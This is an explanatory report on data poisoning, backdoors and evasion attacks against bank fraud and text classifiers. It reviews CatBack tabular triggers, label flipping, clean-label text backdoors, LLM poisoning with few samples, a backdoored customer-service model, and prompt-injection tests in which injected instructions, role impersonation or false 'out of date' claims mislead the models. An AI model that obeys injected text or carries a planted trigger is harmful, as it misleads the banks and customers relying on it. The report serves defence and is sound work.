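Pleiter and colleagues built their triggers largely from numerical columns. Three of them, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), later removed this limit in *CatBack*. Their method temporarily gives each category a number based on how common it is, so the attacker can treat columns such as account type or occupation as numerical. The attacker then searches for a single set of shifts, one per column, that pushes rows towards the target class while keeping their values close to common ones.

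The attacker adds these shifts to the chosen rows, clips values to each column's normal range, and turns the numbers back into valid categories. Because the starting values differ, two poisoned customers can end up with different values in every column, so a search for one repeated combination could find nothing.

The main experiments assumed that the attacker could read the whole training set and change both the values and the labels of 1% to 10% of its rows. But the attacker did not always need to know the victim's model. For the attack on XGBoost, Tajalli and colleagues designed the shifts using TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data.

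Someone must also apply the shifts to a live row at scoring time. A customer can move money to change a balance but can't add ten years to an account's age. The attack is therefore more practical for a data supplier or an insider with access to the live table than for a customer acting alone.

At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for most combinations of model and dataset. One result, 10% for SAINT on bank marketing data, is probably a misprint for 100%, since the attack always succeeded there at higher poison rates. The table below shows the results at a 2% poison rate for one target class in each dataset. For comparison, it includes a cruder attack that Tajalli and colleagues also ran, in which the trigger is a fixed, randomly chosen in-range value in about 8% of the columns.

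| Dataset | Poisoned rows, approximate | CatBack, weakest result on a neural network | CatBack on XGBoost | Random-value trigger on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 520 | 93.4% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| Bank marketing | 180 | 88.2% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Forest types | 9,300 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Card fraud | 4,600 | 95.2% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Particle physics | 176,000 | 99.95% | 100% | 100% |

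(The row counts assume that a training set holds 80% of each dataset, as it did for the census and forest data.)

These card fraud figures are for an attacker who wants payments classified as fraud. An attacker would more often want fraud classified as legitimate, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Tajalli and colleagues report success rates of 99.86% to 99.98% for the target "legitimate" at a 1% poison rate, but they define the rate over all triggered inputs, not just frauds. Only 0.2% of the payments in the dataset are fraudulent, so a model with no backdoor classifies about 99.8% of them as legitimate and would score almost the same. These figures therefore don't show that the trigger can hide a fraud.

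The fraud target would also be easy to spot in the data. Labelling an extra 2% of payments as fraud raises the recorded fraud rate from 0.2% to about 2.2%, an elevenfold increase that would show up even in a basic monthly report.

Tajalli and colleagues also tested the earlier trigger made of common values, and it worked much less well than the 2023 results suggest. On the census data, it produced the target answer for only 2% to 19% of triggered rows, depending on the model. About 24% of people in that dataset belong to the target class, so there is no sign of a working backdoor. On the bank marketing data, the rate ranged from 24% for TabNet to 99% for XGBoost. A bank can't infer from one successful in-range trigger that another will work on its own table.

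Limiting the attacker's access to 10% of the data weakened CatBack mainly on the small datasets. Its success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank marketing data and to between 88% and 95% on the census data. On the three larger datasets it stayed above 99%. A supplier of a tenth of a large bank's records might therefore see enough to design a trigger, if those records resemble the rest.

After the attack, Tajalli and colleagues altered a quarter of the columns in the census test set and in a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the models. CatBack's success rate fell to 19% against TabNet but remained at 99% against SAINT.

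They also tried the attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, whose AutoML tool trains a model automatically from an uploaded table. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the resulting models gave the attacker's answer for 97% to 100% of triggered inputs on all five datasets. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within two percentage points of the clean models', and the service issued no warning. The researchers uploaded the poisoned tables themselves, without breaking into Google's systems. A bank would be exposed to the same attack if it uploaded a supplier's poisoned table without checking it.

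### What flipped labels do

Label flipping without a trigger mostly makes a model worse for everyone. It can badly damage a fraud model because fraud is so rare that a small share of false labels can outnumber the real cases. In their survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng and colleagues cite an insurance model whose recall, the share of frauds it catches, fell from 88% to 47% after an attacker flipped 5% of the labels.

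The result comes from Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained decision trees, on a dataset of a million insurance claims. Besides the fall in recall, they report that accuracy dropped from 97.2% to 74.5%. Precision, the share of fraud alerts that are correct, fell from 0.79 to 0.38, and the share of honest claims wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

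These numbers can't all come from the same test. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, accuracy equals *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false positive rate). For the poisoned model, this gives 0.745 = 0.47*p* + 0.972(1 − *p*), so about 45% of claims would have to be fraudulent, but the reported precision implies only about 3.5%. With 3.5% fraud, the poisoned model's accuracy would have been about 95%, and the attack would have been much less visible than the reported fall in accuracy suggests.

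Kure and colleagues also describe the attack in two different ways. In one passage they flip 5% of all labels, both fraud and non-fraud, and in another they flip 5% of the fraud labels. The clean model's precision, recall and false positive rate imply that about 2% of claims are fraudulent, or 20,000 in a million. Flipping 5% of the fraud labels would change only 1,000 of those million records, which seems far too few to halve recall. Flipping 5% of all labels would change 50,000, and the 49,000 honest claims mislabelled as fraud would outnumber the 19,000 real frauds that kept their label.

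Kure and colleagues also describe flipping the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, which could have put false labels in the test set. If so, with the numbers above, even a perfect fraud detector would have a recall of just 28%, because only 19,000 of the 68,000 claims labelled as fraud would actually be fraudulent. The experiment supports the idea that flipped labels harm fraud models, but a bank shouldn't use the fall from 88% to 47% to estimate its own risk.

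In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) compared random forest, XGBoost and AdaBoost on card fraud data. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training records and 15% of the legitimate ones. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a model that ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment. AdaBoost fell to 0.62, the lowest score in the comparison, when they chose which labels to flip. They call random forest the most robust of the three models, and it scored 0.89 under a backdoor attack.

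A successful backdoor would also leave random forest's score high, so the 0.89 may not mean that the model resisted the attack. To find out, a tester would need the attack success rate on triggered payments, but the abstract doesn't report it or the score before the attack. The comparison is therefore better evidence that flipping chosen labels does harm than that any kind of tree ensemble is safe.

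Flipping selected labels can be damaging because some labels matter more than others. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and colleagues on models that predict market prices. The attacker tested how profitable each training example would have been, then swapped the buy and sell labels of the least profitable. Flipping 10% of the labels in this way increased trading losses by more than 130%. An attacker can also target a single customer by adding a wrongly labelled copy of that customer's row, which matters most for models that take labelled rows as input at prediction time.

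An attacker can sometimes change a label without access to the outcome table. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) describes shoppers who leave an order unpaid until the shop marks it as fraud, then pay so that it is marked legitimate. They might also get a label changed through customer support. A lender that changes loan-default labels after a late payment or a complaint is open to similar manipulation, so it should keep the original label and record the reason for each change.

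### Boosted trees and the traces in the data

Backdoors are a problem for banks that use boosted trees, not only for those that use neural networks. In experiments, XGBoost learned almost all of the triggers that Pleiter and colleagues tried. At a 2% poison rate, CatBack succeeded on XGBoost at least 95% of the time, although its designers had built the trigger on a different model. Even the crude random-value trigger worked almost perfectly.

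This is probably because of how boosting works. The first trees mispredict the false labels on poisoned rows, so later trees are fitted to correct those errors. If all of the poisoned rows have "years with the bank" set to 66, one split at 63 separates them from every real customer. Separating rows by a combination of three ordinary values takes more splits, but a model with hundreds of trees has plenty.

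XGBoost resisted some attacks. Clean-label poisoning on the forest data reached only 83%, and the out-of-range trigger on the particle physics data needed a 1% poison rate to reach 96%. But neither result gives a bank reason to skip testing. The evidence also comes mostly from public datasets and one overlapping group of researchers, who did not attack other boosting programs such as LightGBM and CatBoost. Backdoors in random forests remain largely untested, because the studies by Fashoto and Kure and their colleagues don't report how often a trigger worked.

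Boosted trees are easier to inspect than large neural networks, but the training table may offer clearer evidence. The traces depend on the attack:

| Attack | Traces in the training table | Why a bank might miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range trigger | Values that no real customer could have | Nobody set a valid range for the column |
| Fixed combination of in-range values | The same unusual combination in many rows with one label | Each column looks normal on its own |
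| CatBack | False labels, and small changes in how often categories occur | Poisoned rows need not share any value |
| Clean-label poisoning | An unusual value or combination concentrated in one class | Every label is correct |
| Random label flips | False labels spread across all customers, often with a jump in the rarer outcome | The bank has no independent record of the outcome |
| Chosen label flips | False labels concentrated among certain customers | Overall totals may barely change |

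CatBack and both kinds of label flipping always leave false labels, and so does a fixed or out-of-range trigger planted with changed labels. Recomputing each outcome from the ledger would therefore expose every attack in the table except clean-label poisoning, if the bank holds the payments behind the outcome. It usually doesn't hold them for purchased records, so there it has to rely mainly on searching for odd values and combinations.

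## Classifiers that read transaction text

Some columns in a bank's records contain text, which range checks can't validate. A payment reference can contain almost anything, so an attacker has far more possible triggers to choose from than in a column of amounts or account types. The attacker may not need to break into the bank's systems, because customers and merchants write some of this text themselves during ordinary payments.

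A tabular-text classifier assigns a class to a record that contains both table columns and free text, or to a table row written out as text. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a backdoor in such a classifier trained on bank transaction descriptions, or on records that mix text with columns. The risk to banks is an inference from experiments on film reviews, emails, customer-service requests and general-purpose language models.

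### Two designs, one payment

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a payment will turn out to be fraud. An invented record has five fields:

| Field | Value | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £480.00 | The payer, within the account's limits |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | The bank's systems, though the payer chooses when to pay |
| Merchant name | Harbour Tiles Ltd | The merchant, when it signs up with a payment company |
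| Payment reference | deposit kitchen floor | The payer, or the merchant that issued the invoice |
| Support note | Caller wants higher limit today, builder waiting | Bank staff, often repeating the customer's words |

One design uses a pretrained language model to convert the merchant name, reference and note into perhaps 768 numbers. The amount and the day of the week add two more, and a final layer turns all 770 into a score. If that layer computes a weighted sum, the text might contribute −0.5 and the other two columns +1.2, for a total of 0.7 and a fraud score of 0.67. A trigger in the reference can change only the text's contribution, and would have to lower it by about 3 to bring the score below 0.1.

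In the other design, the bank writes out the whole row as sentences instead of keeping separate columns. Rabbani, Kowsar and Samad (2025), in *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models*, converted rows into text such as "Age is 25. Sex is male." They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, to predict the class from this text. The invented payment would begin "Amount is 480.00. Date is 2026-03-03. Merchant name is Harbour Tiles Ltd." The amount is a few tokens among many, so a trigger could change how the model processes it as well as outweigh it.

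Writing rows as text also makes it harder to tell where one field ends and the next begins. A payer could type "Amount is 5.00" into the reference field, and the model would receive two amounts. DistilGPT2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens per row, so a long email pasted into the support note could push later fields past the cut-off. Both tricks are forms of evasion and do not require poisoned training data. A bank can make them harder by putting the fixed fields first and limiting the length of each text field.

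A bank has little reason to take these risks with a language model if its data is a table of numbers and categories. Boosted trees had the best average rank across the ten datasets that Rabbani and colleagues tested, at 1.9 compared with 3.2 for the fine-tuned language model. A bank has a better reason to use a language model when its data includes free text that a table can't easily hold.

### Why the label holds the attacker back

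A payer can carry out clean-label poisoning through normal use of an account by adding an odd phrase to honest payments. These become training records correctly labeled "legitimate", which is the label a fraudster would want the model to give later payments containing the phrase. As with tabular data, the model can learn correct labels without relying much on the trigger.

In a simple classifier that gives the phrase its own weight, one relabelled fraud can change that weight as much as hundreds of legitimate payments. Each training record containing the phrase changes the weight in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 if the label is "legitimate" and 0 if it is "fraud", and *p* is the model's current estimate of the probability that the payment is legitimate. For an ordinary legitimate payment, *p* might be 0.998, which makes *y* − *p* 0.002. For a fraud that an insider has relabelled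 as legitimate, *p* might be 0.10, which makes it 0.90, or 450 times as large. The difference is smaller early in training, before the model has learned to distinguish fraud from legitimate payments.

In experiments, backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels have needed roughly ten times as many poisoned records as attacks that change them. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, attacked BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, which they had trained to separate positive from negative film reviews. The trigger was a rare nonsense word. Fewer than 300 poisoned records gave a 100% attack success rate when the labels were changed, but the attack needed almost 3,000 with correct labels, in a training set of about 60,600.

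Gupta and Krishna's spam experiment is closer to fraud detection, because the attacker wants a bad item to pass as a good one. The clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 emails, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%, too low for any bank to approve the model. They attribute the drop to the imbalance created by so many extra "not spam" records.

An attacker can do better with records that the model gets wrong, since *y* − *p* is also large for those. Gupta and Krishna replaced words in positive reviews until another model misclassified them as negative, then added the trigger and kept the correct label. This reduced the required number of poisoned records to as little as a fifth.

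Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, selected which records to poison instead of rewriting them. They trained a stand-in model on the victim's labelled data and put the trigger into the records it scored as least likely to belong to their true class. They tested 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger type at a 2% poison rate, or about 140 to 450 records. The average attack success rate was 68%, compared with 42% for records chosen at random.

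The gain is somewhat overstated. In six of the 48 results for random selection, the success rate is exactly zero and clean accuracy is 86.0% or 49.9%, which suggests those models gave every text the same answer. Without these six combinations, the average for random selection rises to about 48%, while the average for chosen records stays at 68%.

The selection method also requires the attacker to read the whole labelled training set. An insider might have that access. A payer wouldn't, but could make honest payments that merely look suspicious, such as large transfers to new recipients, and put the same phrase in each. No one seems to have tested how many of these payments a fraud model's training data would need to contain for the attack to work. If an unusual phrase appears mostly in payments that a bank flagged and later cleared, the bank should find out who wrote it.

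The limit no longer applies when the same person can write the text and influence the outcome. A support agent who writes notes and also closes fraud cases can pair any phrase with any label. A customer can get an honest payment recorded as fraud by disputing it, if the bank accepts the claim without much checking. Enough false disputes could train a model to block payments to a particular merchant, though they wouldn't help anyone get a fraudulent payment approved.

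Some banks may also pay people to label support notes by topic or urgency. Gupta and Krishna point out that an attacker can plant text among unlabelled records and wait for an honest annotator to label it correctly. That label completes the poisoning, and because it is correct, checking the labels would find no error.

### More clean data may not dilute the poison

Evidence from language models suggests that millions of honest payments may not cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned ones. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of whether a large volume of clean data protects a model from a small number of poisoned examples.

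In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

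The attack succeeded on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, while the number of poisoned examples mattered much more.

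*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for models that act by calling software tools. Of 161 fine-tuning runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the training set included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label "7". It also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The resulting classifier mistook 9.8% of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised that rate to 60.5%.

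Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean images help the model link the false label to the patch. If every example of the digits 0 to 4 has both the patch and the false label, the model can link the label to the digit instead. Once the training data also includes unpatched examples with correct labels, only the patch explains the difference. A bank's own ledger could provide the same contrast for a supplier's poisoned records. A test model trained only on the supplier's batch might therefore not reveal a backdoor, even though the same batch would create one once the bank merged it with its other data.

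The figure of 250 documents has little bearing on a bank's classifier. The attacker writes both the trigger and the gibberish that follows in a pretraining document, which is equivalent to controlling the label, and a payer usually can't do that. The poisoned documents also averaged about 1,680 tokens, while a payment reference is a few words. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the behaviour as simple and low-stakes, and says nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Anthropic also argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of examples does.

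A narrower lesson may carry over, which is that a bank shouldn't treat a larger training set as a defence.

### Fifty altered customer-service requests

The experiment closest to a bank's text classifier concerns customer service. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that chooses among permitted answers and returns probabilities instead of writing text. They could not retrain Jev, so they planted backdoors in NanoJev, a separate open-source model with the same kind of interface.

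NanoJev routed requests to billing, technical support or delivery, decided whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, and rated the severity of a problem on a three-point scale. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, generated 1,000 clean training records, 375 of them for routing.

The attack targeted only routing. The researchers copied non-billing requests, put a trigger at the front of each copy and changed its label to "billing". They added 50 or 100 of these copies, which they call poison rates of 5% and 10%. They trained NanoJev both to imitate the recorded labels and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match the labels. The table shows the share of triggered routing requests that went to billing, averaged over three runs. The original model sent 2% of them to billing.

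| Training method | Poisoned copies | Trigger "cf" | Trigger "james bond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating labels | 50 | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| Imitating labels | 100 | 92.9% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 96.4% | 100% |

Accuracy on triggered requests for the cancellation and severity tasks combined was between 91.6% and 94.8%, compared with 95.2% for the original model. Wang and colleagues pooled the two tasks, so the effect on each is unknown. The trigger had little effect because the attacker had added 125 triggered records from these tasks with correct labels. A tester who tried the trigger phrase only on these tasks would therefore have seen little drop in accuracy.

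The meaningful name worked better than the nonsense word "cf" in every setting. A bank should also worry more about the name, since a plausible name in a payment reference would attract less attention.

The 5% figure understates the attack. About 12% of the routing data was poisoned (50 poisoned copies added to 375 clean records). The routing test set had only 75 requests, so one request could change a run's success rate by more than a percentage point.

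Clean accuracy across the three tasks rose from 84% to between 90% and 94%, because NanoJev also learned the tasks during the poisoned training. A buyer could easily take that improvement as a reason to trust the model. The study does not report results for a NanoJev fine-tuned on the clean records alone, so readers can't tell how much the backdoor reduced accuracy.

The attacker here was a malicious model provider who controlled the data, labels and training, and so had much more power than a payer has. Wang and colleagues also describe a fraud model that clears a suspicious transfer when "cf" appears, and a bank that asks Jev whether to approve a $25,000 payment. Both are illustrations, and the probabilities printed beside them are not experimental results.

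### Prompt injection needs no poisoned data

Prompt injection misleads an uncorrupted model through text added at prediction time. For example, an attacker might write in a payment reference that the fraud team has already approved the transfer. A backdoor trigger can be meaningless text, because it works only through an association that someone planted during training.

Wang and colleagues tested prompt injection on all three tasks, using 200 requests per task. The correct answer to each request differed from the one the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer, with Jev first and NanoJev second.

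| Added text | Support routing | Cancellation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 1.2% | 0% / 6.0% | 0% / 0% |
| An instruction to ignore the context | 96.5% / 68.2% | 100% / 100% | 47.0% / 100% |
| A message posing as another role | 93.5% / 57.0% | 0% / 100% | 86.7% / 100% |
| A claim that the context is out of date, with invented evidence | 100% / 73.5% | 100% / 100% | 97.2% / 100% |

Jev answered every request correctly without the added text, but that accuracy didn't protect it when the text was added. The message posing as another role caused wrong answers on two tasks and none on the third, so a bank can't use results from one task to predict how vulnerable the model will be on another.

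A reference model can help tell the two attacks apart. If a suspicious phrase changes both the suspect model's answer and the reference model's, the cause is probably the meaning of the words or a pattern in clean data. If the phrase changes only the suspect model's answer, a backdoor is more likely. The comparison is unreliable when both models start from the same pretrained language model, because both may have inherited a backdoor from it.

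The remedies also differ, since retraining on trusted data doesn't protect against a convincing false statement. A fine-tuned classifier that returns only a score may be less likely than Jev to follow instructions, though invented evidence could still make its score wrong. Combining a text encoder with numeric columns should offer some protection, since a false statement about the amount can't change the amount column. These last two points are inferences, and a bank would have to test them on its own model.

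### Deciding which text to keep

A bank can avoid some of this risk by leaving out text that doesn't improve predictions. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) compared results on eight industrial datasets that mix free text with columns, using the full records, only the text, and only the columns. GPT-4o-mini, which had seen no labelled examples, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.677 on the full records, 0.687 on the text alone and 0.640 on the columns alone.

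Those numbers don't predict how useful text would be in a trained fraud model, but a bank can run the same comparison one field at a time. If the payment reference adds nothing measurable, dropping it removes the easiest place for a payer to plant a trigger. If the support note adds a lot, the bank may reasonably keep it, as long as the staff who write the notes can't also decide the outcomes of fraud cases.

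## Fraud models retrained on their own decisions

A bank that regularly retrains its fraud model can end up training on false labels even if nobody tampers with its database. The bank investigates the payments the model flags and lets the others through. If it stores every payment that went through as "legitimate", any fraud the model missed enters the next training set with the wrong label. The next model learns that such payments are normal and may miss slightly more blatant fraud.

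To exploit this loop, an attacker only needs to be able to make payments from somebody's account. The result resembles label flipping, except that the bank's own process assigns the false label. Each successful fraud is an evasion attack when it gets past the model and becomes data poisoning when the bank trains on it. The attack is not a backdoor because it has no trigger.

### One account over three retrainings

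Suppose a bank blocks transfers to new payees if they exceed a certain limit. At each retraining, it sets the limit halfway between the largest new-payee transfer labelled "legitimate" and the smallest labelled "fraud". These are €300 and €900 at first, so the limit is €600. An attacker who controls one customer's account sends a new payee a transfer just below the limit before each retraining.

| Round | Limit before the transfer | Fraudulent transfer | Stored label | Limit after retraining |
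|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €600 | €550 | Legitimate | €725 |
| 2 | €725 | €700 | Legitimate | €800 |
| 3 | €800 | €780 | Legitimate | €840 |

The attacker takes €2,030. If the bank had never retrained, the attacker could still have sent €550 three times and taken €1,650. Evasion therefore accounts for €1,650 of the loss and poisoning for the other €380.

If the customer reports the first transfer before the bank retrains, the bank changes its label to "fraud". This makes €550 the smallest known fraud and lowers the limit to €425. The transfer then makes the rule stricter instead of looser, so the attack works only if the bank retrains before it learns of the fraud.

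A single payment has a large effect here because the rule depends on only two records. A real model learns from hundreds of thousands of payments, so one more false label might change nothing. Researchers disagree about whether fraudsters could add enough false labels to affect the model.

### The dispute over volume

In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review with a co-author at the payment company Worldline, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to influence training, because production systems process so many transactions. Fraudsters also have a limited supply of stolen cards, and they can't be sure that an accepted payment has succeeded, because investigators may review it later.

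But the review also acknowledges that retraining can give the newest data a disproportionate influence, which may partly offset the problem of volume.

An experiment in *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) gives the sceptics some support. It mixed fraud into data that a detector treated as legitimate. At the natural rates of 0.8% and 1.9%, this did little harm. At 10%, the detection rate for one type of disguised fraud fell from 80.5% to 39.0% on one dataset, but did not fall on the other. For a bank with 500,000 payments in its training set, 10% would mean 50,000 undetected frauds. However, the added frauds were not designed to shift the model.

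An attacker may not need to change the model's decisions for every customer. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that repeatedly target the same 30 customers over two months. Its experiments test the review's main argument, although it does not cite the review.

They chose the victims at random, and a more selective attacker might do better. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) used data from an e-commerce platform to predict which customers a fraud detector protects least. In its simulated attacks, which covered only evasion, targeting those customers increased the takings by 30% or 166%, depending on how the attacker generated the frauds.

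The remaining objection is the effort the attack requires. Paladini and colleagues assume that the attacker can watch each victim's payments, probably through malware. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) discuss earlier attacks with the same requirement and argue that infecting a device is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how many attacks a fraudster can carry out. They also point out that investigators see only a few suspicious transactions, so a fraud that passes the automatic check may stay labelled as legitimate unless the customer complains.

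### Thirty accounts for two months

Paladini and colleagues used two datasets of real transfers from one Italian bank. The bank's models were trained on about 476,000 transfers made in 2014 and 2015, and the attacker trained a stand-in model on an older set of 588,000. Frauds made up about 1% of each dataset, and nearly all of them were synthetic.

In each simulation, the attacker checked planned transfers against the stand-in model and reduced the amount of any it rejected. About nine in ten still failed this check. The attacker sent the rest in the victims' names, and the bank's own model scored them. If the model flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account; otherwise, it added the transfer to the training data as legitimate. The bank retrained its model every week or every two weeks, and the attacker then tried to take more.

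The researchers attacked six types of model with three strategies, ranging from greedy to cautious, and averaged three runs of each. The table gives the range of these averages when the bank retrained every two weeks.

| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows | Victims whose accounts the bank froze | Total taken from 30 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Some of the victims' past payments | 54% to 91% | €41,995 to €349,876 |
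| Gray-box | Also the model's input features and retraining schedule | 53% to 90% | €50,892 to €388,342 |
| White-box | Everything, including the training data and parameters | 0% | €213,026 to €1,029,231 |

Paladini and colleagues report that the bank detected 55% to 91% of black-box and gray-box attacks. But they count a victim as protected even if the bank froze the account only after some of the frauds had succeeded.

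Knowing the features and schedule did not consistently help the attacker, so a bank gains little by keeping them secret. The choice of model mattered more. With limited knowledge, the attacker never took more than about €105,000 when the bank used the random forest or the active-learning system, which combined a random forest with a detector of unusual payments. The worst loss exceeded €300,000 for each of the other three models, which were logistic regression, the neural network and the support vector machine.

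Some features of the simulation favor the attacker. Customers never report a fraud, although someone who lost several thousand euros would probably notice within two months. The attacker's training data also comes from the same bank. But the bank's models flag an unusually high share of legitimate transfers, between 4% and 9%. Ant International intervenes in only 0.5% of transactions, according to Han and colleagues. A bank that can investigate so few payments would probably freeze fewer of the victims' accounts.

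In the black-box and gray-box attacks, the poison rate (accepted frauds as a share of all transfers) was between 0.011% and 0.024%, or roughly 55 to 115 transfers. The attacker can steal a lot of money with few transactions, but with so few false labels, it is less clear that retraining on them contributed much to the theft.

### How much of the theft came from poisoning?

Paladini and colleagues report that the attacker's weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average. They attribute the growth to poisoning, but at least two other causes could have contributed. They did not run the same attack against a model that never retrains, so, unlike in the single-account example, nobody can tell how much of the loss poisoning caused.

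One is the attacker's own plan, which raised the amounts by 75% to 175% per round, subject to caps. An attacker who had found a weakness in a fixed model could also have started with small amounts and then tried larger ones.

Accepted fraud also changes the victim's payment history. The models score each transfer partly on the customer's recent totals and averages, and on how often the customer has paid the same account. Once the bank accepts a fraudulent €2,000 transfer, the next one looks less unusual for that customer, even if the model never changes. A bank that discovers a fraud should therefore remove it from the customer's history as well as correct its label.

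In the white-box attacks, every fraud went undetected from the first round, before any retraining on the attacker's transfers, so evasion alone must explain a good part of those losses. Retraining also favored recent data only mildly, counting a four-month-old transfer about half as much as a new one. Frauds designed to look like ordinary payments don't give a model an easy pattern to learn, unlike the 37 table rows that planted a backdoor with an impossible value.

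Poisoning is still possible, since a hundred false labels could matter if the model has few other examples of similar payments. A bank can run the missing comparison on its own past data by sending the same simulated frauds to a model that retrains and to a copy that does not. Both should use the same updated customer histories, so that any difference in results comes from retraining.

### Training on simulated frauds

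Paladini and colleagues propose a defence that trains the model to recognize such frauds before an attacker tries them. At each retraining, the bank selects some recent, real transfers. It keeps the amount and time, which an attacker would choose to match the customer's habits, and changes details that are harder to imitate, such as the receiving account and the network connection. In the paper's example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish account, made at the same time from a different network.

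The bank then scores the altered transfers with a preliminary model. It keeps those the model wrongly accepts, labels them "fraud", and puts them in the training set in place of the originals. It then trains the final model on this set. The method assumes that the original training data is clean and that the bank knows roughly how such attacks work.

The table shows the average amount, in thousands of euros, that a black-box attacker stole across the three strategies. For comparison, it includes a defence that removes outliers from the training data.

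| Model | No defence | Outlier removal | Simulated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 | 62 | 49 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 289 | 63 |
| Neural network | 267 | 228 | 114 |
| Random forest | 55 | 80 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 236 | 25 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 178 | 1 |

According to the paper's introduction, when attackers had limited knowledge, the defence reduced average thefts by 31.89% to 95.55% where it did not stop them completely. The detailed results don't match this. The 31.89% is an increase, which occurred when a cautious black-box attacker targeted the active-learning system. Of the 36 combinations of model, strategy and limited knowledge, the defence stopped the theft completely in five and reduced it by 12.84% to 99.52% in thirty. Against white-box attackers, it reduced the theft by 18% to 84%.

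The defence worked mainly by blocking the first attempt on an account, which stops the theft and keeps the fraud out of the next training set. It was less effective once a first fraud had succeeded. With the support vector machine, the attacker's weekly takings then grew faster than they had without the defence, by up to 256%. But the bank had frozen about 96% of the accounts in those runs, so the figure is based on only one or two victims per run.

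Outlier removal, which discards training records that differ from a trusted sample, did little because the attacker had matched the victims' usual amounts and times. Across all black-box and gray-box tests, the change in average theft ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. Paladini and colleagues attribute this variation to the random choice of victims.

If the choice of victims can change the results that much, the 32% rise for the active-learning system may also be chance. But against black-box attackers, the defence did help this system less than it helped the other models. An active-learning system normally asks people to label the most informative cases. This one combined a random forest with an autoencoder, a network that flags payments unlike those it has seen. An autoencoder doesn't normally learn from fraud labels, so labelling simulated transfers "fraud" probably taught it nothing.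 Training on those transfers may even have made it treat similar ones as normal.

The defence also increased false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the model. If a bank wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate transfers, the defence would raise that to roughly 5,700 to 9,100. The increase is hard to avoid because an honest customer who pays a new supplier from a new phone looks much like the simulated attacker.

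### Late reports and missing outcomes

Banks do correct some labels when a customer reports fraud, or disputes a card payment and has it reversed (a chargeback). But Han and colleagues note that chargebacks can arrive months after the transaction. A model retrained in the meantime will have learned from the false label. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes fraudulent accounts that were missing from a platform's earlier list of confirmed fraudsters because the platform banned them only under later fraud cases.

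According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay in outcomes that affects all payments equally only makes the measured performance out of date. The measurement becomes biased if whether the bank sees a payment's outcome depends on the model's decision or on the outcome itself.

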